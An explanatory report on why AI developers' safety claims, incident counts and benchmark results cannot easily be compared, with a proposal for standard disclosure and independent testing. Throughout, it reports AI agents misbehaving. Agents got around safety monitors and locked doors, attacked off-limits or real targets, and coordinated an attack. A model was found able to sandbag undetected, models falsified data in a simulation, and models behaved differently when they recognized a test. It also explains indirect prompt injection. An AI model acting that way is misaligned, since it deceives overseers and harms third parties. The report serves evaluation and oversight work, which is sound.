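Suppose one developer's agents perform 10 million tasks and misbehave 10 times per million, or 100 times in all. The developer notices 20 of these cases and publishes 19. A second developer's agents perform 2 million tasks and misbehave 50 times per million, also 100 times in all, but this developer notices only two cases and publishes both. The second developer publishes about a tenth as many cases as the first, even though its agents misbehave five times as often.

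Forlini reports that OpenAI classed two of the October cases as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Six cases that OpenAI published in September were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Fried and Sabin (2026) add in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Its published count could therefore have gone up that autumn even if its agents were behaving better.

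It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Russo describes an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged messages through a shared server, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One developer might count that as a single incident and another as 700.

A fairer comparison would apply the same monitor and the same definition of misbehavior to a random sample of each developer's logs, and report cases per thousand tasks of each type. Using two independent monitors would also help estimate how many cases they miss. Suppose one finds 12 cases, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first has then caught six of the second's ten. If it catches the same share of all cases, there were about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, four more than the two found between them. Ecologists estimate animal populations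 this way. The estimate will be too low if some misbehavior is hard for both monitors to spot, which is likely when an agent hides what it has done.

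## Can safety claims in developers' own reports be compared?

Developers also look for misbehavior before they release a model. They publish the results in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and how it did on safety tests. Some also publish *risk reports*, which argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

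Safety claims are harder to compare than scores on programming tasks. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that nearly all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on safety benchmarks is patchy. Each developer may also choose which threat to test for, how to test for it, how hard the attacker tries, and what result it would consider worrying.

A solved task proves that an agent can solve it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a different attack might succeed. Developers have every reason to get the best out of their agents on a programming test, but the less effort they put into attacking their own models, the safer those models look. Tougher attacks can therefore make the safer system look worse, as city driving did to Company B.

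### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can plant text in emails, web pages or code to redirect an agent that reads them, for example to make it leak private data. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. The *attack success rate* is the share of such attacks that work.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system it trained to attack them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a 3.77% success rate for these attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.21% for the newer Astra, along with results on attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card for that model, and Digital Applied (2026) took figures for two later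 Anthropic models from their system cards.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 3.77% | Average over attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 0.21% | Average over attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's | 27.0% | At least one success in 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's | 8.5% | At least one success in 15 attempts, safeguards on |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's, coding | 0% | 200 attempts, no safeguards |
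| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's, graphical interface | 17.8% | One attempt, no safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's, graphical interface | 78.6% | 200 attempts, no safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's, graphical interface | 57.1% | 200 attempts, safeguards on |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's, coding | 2.09% | Attacker adapts, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's, coding | 0.41% | Attacker adapts, 200 attempts per scenario |

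Astra's 0.21% and Fable 5's 0.41% don't show that Astra is about twice as hard to fool, because the two figures come from different attackers, different kinds of work and different numbers of attempts. Any one of these differences could matter more than a factor of two. For example, with the same number of attempts, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment but succeeded 78.6% of the time through a graphical interface.

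Even comparisons between one company's models can be unclear. In coding, attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against the older Opus 4.6. The newer model may be easier to fool, or Anthropic may have improved its attacker. Developers also change their tests. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and Anthropic judged the robustness of Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark.

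OpenAI's two tests give different estimates of how much Astra improved on Sol. The attack success rate fell 18-fold on the company's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. The counting rule explains little of the difference. If attempts are independent, Gray Swan's figures correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a 3.5-fold fall. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks both to train and to test Astra, so Astra may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. Or a few of Gray Swan's scenarios may defeat nearly every model and keep the average success rate up. Either way, the threefold improvement is the safer estimate of what a customer would get against an unfamiliar attacker.

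### The same attackers for everyone

Public competitions avoid some of these problems by letting the same crowd attack many systems. In 2025 Andy Zou and colleagues reported on one in which participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. A successor, reported in March 2026, covered only indirect prompt injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

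A 17-fold spread on shared scenarios is much better evidence of a difference than two companies' separate reports, but it is not an exact measure because attackers adapt to their results. Someone who finds an attack that works can submit many variants of it, and someone whose attacks on a model keep failing may stop trying.

Organizers can avoid this by collecting attacks and running the same ones on every model, which is how Gray Swan built the set of 1,810 attacks that OpenAI used. However, a fixed set goes out of date. Those attacks come from competitions that ended by April 2026, five months before Astra's release, so the attackers could not look for Astra's own weaknesses. Similarly, OpenAI expects earlier GPT models to do worse on its fixed set of *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, because attackers designed them to defeat those models. A rival's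 model might also do well on that set just because it differs from those earlier GPT models.

A shared test can also produce an overall ranking that doesn't hold in every setting. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists five models on a test from May 2026:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% |
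| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% |

But every attack worked on all five models in the 15 cases set in a group chat, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. Claude's overall lead would therefore not help a company whose agent reads group chats.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. This result means more than the company's own 0.41%, because others had taken the same test. Comparing Mythos 5 with Astra's 8.5% would require knowing that both were tested with the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards. Safeguards can matter a great deal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are a single model released with two levels of protection.

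### When an ability counts as dangerous

Developers set thresholds for abilities such as hacking, and promise stronger precautions once a model crosses them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity ability as "Critical" if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them;
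- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach this level. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind instead based its threshold on whether a model gives attackers enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. A model that helped thousands of amateurs but needed a person at every step could cross Google's threshold without reaching OpenAI's "Critical" level. Anthropic's August risk report covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons, but does not treat cyberattacks as a separate threat.

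So Astra's "Critical" label, which Claude does not have, doesn't show which is better at hacking. Anthropic evidently considers its own model's hacking ability dangerous, since it blocks certain cybersecurity tasks in Fable 5.1, the version for general use.

Tests of dangerous abilities also reverse the usual incentive to score high, because a low score is reassuring. A developer will get a low score if it gives its model a poor scaffold or too little time. The model could also lower its score by underperforming on purpose, known as *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that Astra can sandbag without its monitors detecting it, at least when told to, but did not report Astra doing so unprompted in these tests.

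Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised two between its February and August reports, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A statement that a model is below either threshold may therefore mean different things in the two reports.

People who have seen the same evidence can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

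### Tests for misbehavior

To find out whether a model breaks rules when nobody has asked it to, developers put it in situations that tempt it to do so. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra several such tests:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety monitor that had refused a request | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or a locked door in the software | 64% | 19% |
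| Attacked an off-limits target during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Did something seriously wrong in a simulation of everyday coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on all five. This comparison is fair because both models faced the same situations, unlike models tested by different companies. But Sol's rates range from about 0.1% to 64%, depending on how tempting OpenAI made the test. If a rival reported a rate of 5% on its own test, readers couldn't tell whether its model did better or worse than Sol.

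The last test in the table is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier agents, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had both models continue from there while another model imitated the software tools. A monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a reduction of 53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the cases are independent. Two developers could use this design to compare their models without publishing the tasks, though the monitor would have to be neutral. OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from its customers'.

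Instructions change these results, just as they change ability scores. In another set of workplace tests, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna caused unintended harm in 19.7% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. When OpenAI gave both models its standard policy on when to ask the user for permission, the rates fell to 7.2% for Luna and 8.0% for Sol, which reversed their order. Both gaps between the models are small enough that chance might explain them.

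The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even larger effect. It placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500.

In an earlier AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Although the same independent tester produced both figures, Astra's 12% and Mythos 5's 21% don't show that Astra is better behaved, because the tests differed. Mythos 5 had real internet access and its actions affected real people, whereas every system that Astra attacked was simulated. AISI also designed Astra's test after seeing models misbehave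 in this way.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well only because it has noticed that someone is testing it. If it behaves well in every test it recognizes, and recognizes tempting and harmless tests equally often, then

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

Suppose model A misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those, while model B misbehaves in 0.4% of real tasks and recognizes no tests. A's measured rate would be 0.1% and B's would be 0.4%, so A would look four times safer even though it misbehaves more often in real tasks.

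Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, checked Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, for signs that it recognized tests. At the highest effort setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. By the formula, if Astra recognized half the tests, its rate would only double and would still be far below Sol's.

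But the formula could badly understate the problem. Astra may recognize some tests without writing that it has, or it may mainly recognize the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

OpenAI tried to check whether recognizing tests explained Astra's lead over Sol in its simulation of coding work. Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This makes it less likely that recognition explains the lead, but the check depends on what the models write. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and can do more without one, so such checks may be becoming less reliable.

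Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking exercise was a simulation, and sometimes spotted errors in it. If it attacked only because it recognized that nobody could be hurt, the 12% figure would overstate the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking real actions, so attacking only targets that seem fake is not much of a safeguard.

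For the same reason, researchers disagree about how to interpret improvements. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. This was also METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

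It is also hard to tell whether companies have merely taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. OpenAI built the first two tests in its table after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have practiced on those tests, but it may have practiced on similar situations.

### When rivals test each other's models

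In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the safety of the other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found serious misalignment. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. The result for o3 is more convincing because it came from a rival's test, as did Claude's win on OpenAI's GDPval.

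OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In a test of factual questions without web access, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements. Which behavior is safer depends on whether a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

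*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, notes that both companies switched off some safeguards and that the settings were simulated. The results therefore describe the models more than the products people used. OpenAI also cautioned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. A tester unfamiliar with a model may miss its weaknesses or give it a setup that doesn't suit it.

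METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the company's control. It covered all four companies over the same month. This removes two of the usual obstacles to comparison, because one outside group chose both the threat and the period.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

Anthropic has also let METR review its risk reports before or after publication. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

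Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

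Outside readers could therefore have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for the wrong reason. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, it may rise with the next model, whereas good safeguards might have kept it low. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone, so they could assess Anthropic's argument but not check the tests and logs behind it.

In November METR published a review of the section on automated research, for which Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the previous version, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

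METR had greater access, but its readers did not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it.

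Anthropic's reason is understandable, since details of how it speeds up its research would help competitors. But readers can't weigh the evidence themselves. To compare Anthropic with OpenAI on this point, they would have to rely on a reviewer who had seen equivalent records at both companies and applied the same standard to each.

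## What would developers have to publish or submit to?

Outsiders could get better evidence if developers published fuller records of their own tests, or if someone else did the testing. Neither would fix every problem described so far.

| Failure | Fuller disclosure | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| One developer had easier roads or tasks | Repairs it where both have results in the same strata | Repairs it, since every system gets the same tasks |
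| The tests share no tasks | Helps only if developers add anchor tasks | Repairs it |
| Tools, time or attempts differed | Reveals the difference but can't remove it | Repairs it if the tester controls the settings |
| Developers counted failures differently | Repairs it if they publish every event | Repairs it |
| Developers withheld bad results | Helps only if someone can check that the record is complete | Repairs it for the tests the outsider runs |
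| The model trained on the test | Hardly helps | Helps if the tasks are new or secret |
| Serious failures are rare | Helps, since large fleets supply the data | Hardly helps |

Disclosure matters more for cars than for coding agents, which an outsider can test for a few thousand dollars. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi's rate was lower, an independent tester would need roughly 250 million miles without a death, almost as many as Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026.

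### A minimum record

To tell a better system from an easier test, an outsider needs at least the following from each developer:

1. **Exposure and results by stratum.** For cars, this means miles and crashes by road type, area and hour. For agents, it means attempts and successes by kind and size of task.
2. **Operating conditions**, including the exact software version and scaffold.
3. **The counting rule**, with a record of each event so that others can apply a different rule.
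4. **Every run**, including discarded variants, dropped tasks and whole tests that the developer decided not to report.
5. **Results on anchor tasks** that rivals also attempted. For cars, the nearest equivalent is driving in the same strata.

The record of each event matters because the threshold for counting can greatly change the total. In one Waymo study, 48% of the crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph.

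The list of runs is the hardest item to enforce, since readers can't see what is missing from it. Developers could make omissions visible by announcing their tests in advance, as drug companies do with trials. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, recommend that companies publish their human baselines and choose their reporting periods before they analyze results. They point out that more data also gives a company more opportunities to pick a flattering comparison.

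### What existing standards leave out

Three existing standards cover parts of this record. *RAVE checklist*, by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), contains 15 recommendations for comparing driverless fleets with human drivers. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Every Eval Ever*, by Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), provides a common file format for AI test results and a public repository to hold them.

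| Minimum record | RAVE | STREAM | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by stratum | Locations required, breakdown recommended | Number of test questions only | Results for each task, optional |
| Operating conditions | Includes human supervision | Version, safeguards and test methods | Has fields for them, often blank |
| Counting rule | Required | Required | Has fields for it |
| Every run | Reasons for leaving out outcomes, recommended | Number of runs, for reported tests | Only what someone submits |
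| Anchor tasks | Human baseline instead | Human or other comparison | Only where models happen to share a test |

RAVE divides its detailed items into "required" and "recommended". It requires a study to use matching units and deal with differences in how each side reports crashes, but only recommends correcting for differences in exposure, the problem that put Company A ahead of Company B. Researchers must describe their method well enough for someone with the same data to repeat it, but they don't have to release the data. A company could therefore meet every requirement without publishing its miles by road type. At the end of 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one company, their own, that had released both crash and mileage data in enough detail for outsiders to use.

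The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile. Tesla reports miles per crash, which can make different reductions in crash rate look equal. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where they average 250,000. Both exceed the human baseline by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and the second has 50% fewer.

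STREAM covers operating conditions better than RAVE, but it is a standard for how well a developer reports a test, not for how good the test is. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. For example, none fully described how the testers had tried to elicit the model's best performance, or stated what result would have disproved the company's conclusion.

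Even when all three companies used versions of the same virology test, they reported it differently. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. Companies could fix much of this by each reporting what the others already report. But two developers could both satisfy STREAM with entirely different tests, and its checklist doesn't require them to list tests they ran but didn't report.

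Every Eval Ever is the most useful of the three for comparing systems, because it collects the results themselves. By May 2026 it held over 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record has a field for whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. Such records are needed because a model's score can depend on the testing program used. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7 on the MMLU exam questions with one program and 48.8 with another.

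Batzner and colleagues also used the repository to put three unrelated datasets on one scale with item response theory: GPQA Diamond (science questions), JudgeBench (tests of AI judges) and Wordle Arena (a word game). Wordle Arena's tasks were generally the hardest and varied the most in difficulty. The shared scale is possible because the repository can store the outcome of each task as well as the average. However, using one scale means assuming that a single ability covers both science and word games.

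The repository is large because it accepts incomplete records. Averaged over its 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the model's randomness setting or output limit, and 27% name the service that ran the model. Developers don't have to contribute, so the repository can't correct for scores they withhold.

### What happened when outsiders retested

| System | Developer's result | Outsider's result |
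|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, virology | 59%, level with the older o1 | 44%, against 35% for o1 |
| OpenAI's o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | Level with models 2 months old | Level with a model 8 months old |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.6 on a secret test |

In the virology case, OpenAI had asked o1 and o3 to pick one correct answer, and both may have reached the highest score that version of the test allowed. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked them to find all the correct answers, o3 scored nine points higher than o1 on a skill that could be dangerous. OpenAI's report came out before SecureBio's recommended method, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but readers of the report would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

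FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024, four months before releasing the model. Epoch then tested the released version, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had probably used more computing power, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model differed from the one tested in December. OpenAI's score may well have been accurate, but it was for a system that customers could not buy.

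The other two retests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) chose its set of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results and ran all the models with the same scaffold and token limits. These are some of the scores, with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek's own figures had put level with V4:

| Test | Secret? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
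|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | No | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 46% | 63% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, so DeepSeek had not misreported it. The overall difference came from which tests each side chose. V4 did worst on the secret tests, which could mean it had trained on public ones. But it also trailed by 14 points on the public hacking test, so it may just be weaker at hacking and at some tasks that use tools. On CAISI's combined scale, V4's odds of solving a given task were about a third of Opus 4.6's.

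CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found much the same pattern. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, but GLM-5.2 solved only 42% of PortBench. Z.ai had published no results on misuse or on attacks that hijack an agent, and CAISI tested for both. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but the model never refused to help in ten exercises on building software exploits.

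In these cases, and in the Epoch AI checks described earlier, outsiders usually confirmed a developer's score when they repeated the same test under similar settings. The large gaps appeared when they changed the test, the settings or the version of the model. An audit that only checks published numbers would therefore miss most of the problem.

Independent testers have interests too. CAISI's duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the center's new name. These interests don't make its numbers wrong, and it chose its tests in advance. But these two reports cover Chinese developers' claims, so they don't show whether American developers' claims would shrink as much.

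Testers can also make mistakes. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the order of the data had changed, so the two runs used different examples. On another, the official run of one model contained only blank answers, which had scored zero.

### Hidden and rotating tests

A fixed public test loses its value as its questions end up in training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by writing new school mathematics problems to match those in the public test GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though the leading models scored about the same on both sets. Developers can also improve the narrow skill a test measures without copying any answers, which raises the score faster than the model's usefulness.

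Secret tasks prevent copying as long as they stay secret. CAISI could run the Chinese models on its own servers because their developers had released the weights. It had to send its tasks to American models through cloud services, whose operators could in principle keep them. An evaluator can reduce this risk with a contract that forbids keeping the tasks, or by writing new tasks for each round. New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so each round also needs to reuse some tasks from the previous round for comparison, and these are the most likely to have leaked.

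Keeping a test secret doesn't make it broader or more realistic. PortBench measures how well a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, which many customers will never need. A buyer still has to add tasks from its own work.

Both approaches have supporters in the US government. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a new NIST program will grade models on exclusive data. Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for public, standardized tests with results that people can interpret. Taylor has a point, because outsiders can't find the faults in a secret test, and public scrutiny exposed serious faults in SWE-bench Verified. A reasonable compromise is to keep the current tasks secret, publish a few examples, and release the rest when the next round replaces them.

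### Face recognition

NIST has run a test of this kind for face recognition software since 2000, and has accepted new entries continuously since 2017. Developers send compiled software, which keeps their source code private. NIST runs it on its own computers, using visa photos, police mugshots and other images that the developers never see. It publishes the results under each developer's name. It also limits how often a developer may submit, which makes it harder to try dozens of variants and keep the one that scored best by chance.

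Face recognition software can miss a true match or wrongly match two different people. A developer can reduce either error by changing the threshold for declaring a match, but this increases the other. NIST compares how many true matches each product misses when all of them are set to the same rate of false matches, so a developer can't improve its rank just by moving the threshold.

NIST also reports results by subgroup. In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm, a difference that an overall error rate would have hidden. The program has also tracked progress consistently. The share of searches that failed to find the right person fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018.

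Participation is voluntary, and Amazon did not take part in the 2019 study, although American police were using its product. The test covers only the software, while errors in practice also depend on cameras, lighting and the person who checks the match. AI agents would be harder to test this way because their developers guard the weights closely and the models need expensive hardware.

### Objections and replies

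Companies object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets. Mileage by neighborhood and hour could show a rival where customers are. Waymo publishes mileage by map cell without apparent harm, although it leaves out individual trips, and publishing those would also threaten passengers' privacy. Carmakers with nearly 70% of the US market pool crash data on driver-assistance features through a partnership called PARTS, in which the nonprofit MITRE holds the data. This only partly answers the objection, because PARTS protects the companies' identities and publishes results for the whole fleet. Its reports therefore can't help a buyer choose between carmakers. To allow that comparison, an intermediary would need permission to publish results by company.

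Details of a weapons test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold these details from the public, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the body, but they no longer depend on the developer alone.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for large companies than for small ones. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting expensive agent tests. Sharing results avoids much of this expense. A rule could also exempt small developers, though buyers would then know least about the newest competitors.

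Developers can fairly complain that a shared test favors a rival's design. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt, so CAISI used that prompt. Testing each system in the setup where it performs best, as described earlier, would resolve most such complaints.

The choice of tester is also a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would reduce the pressure to please a client, which is a concern even when a reviewer is as critical as METR was of Anthropic. Access alone is not enough either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have promised access to outsiders, and asks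 how to make the results useful. To rank companies, evaluators would need equal access to each.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

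New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

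Federal testing is voluntary under both CAISI's agreements with developers and a White House framework for testing frontier models, which the government finalized in August 2026 but had not released by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

None of the three state laws appears to require comparable results. An Illinois auditor might find that a company broke its own safety rules, but another company's rules may differ. Two developers could comply with all three laws and still publish results from tests that have no tasks, settings or counting rules in common.
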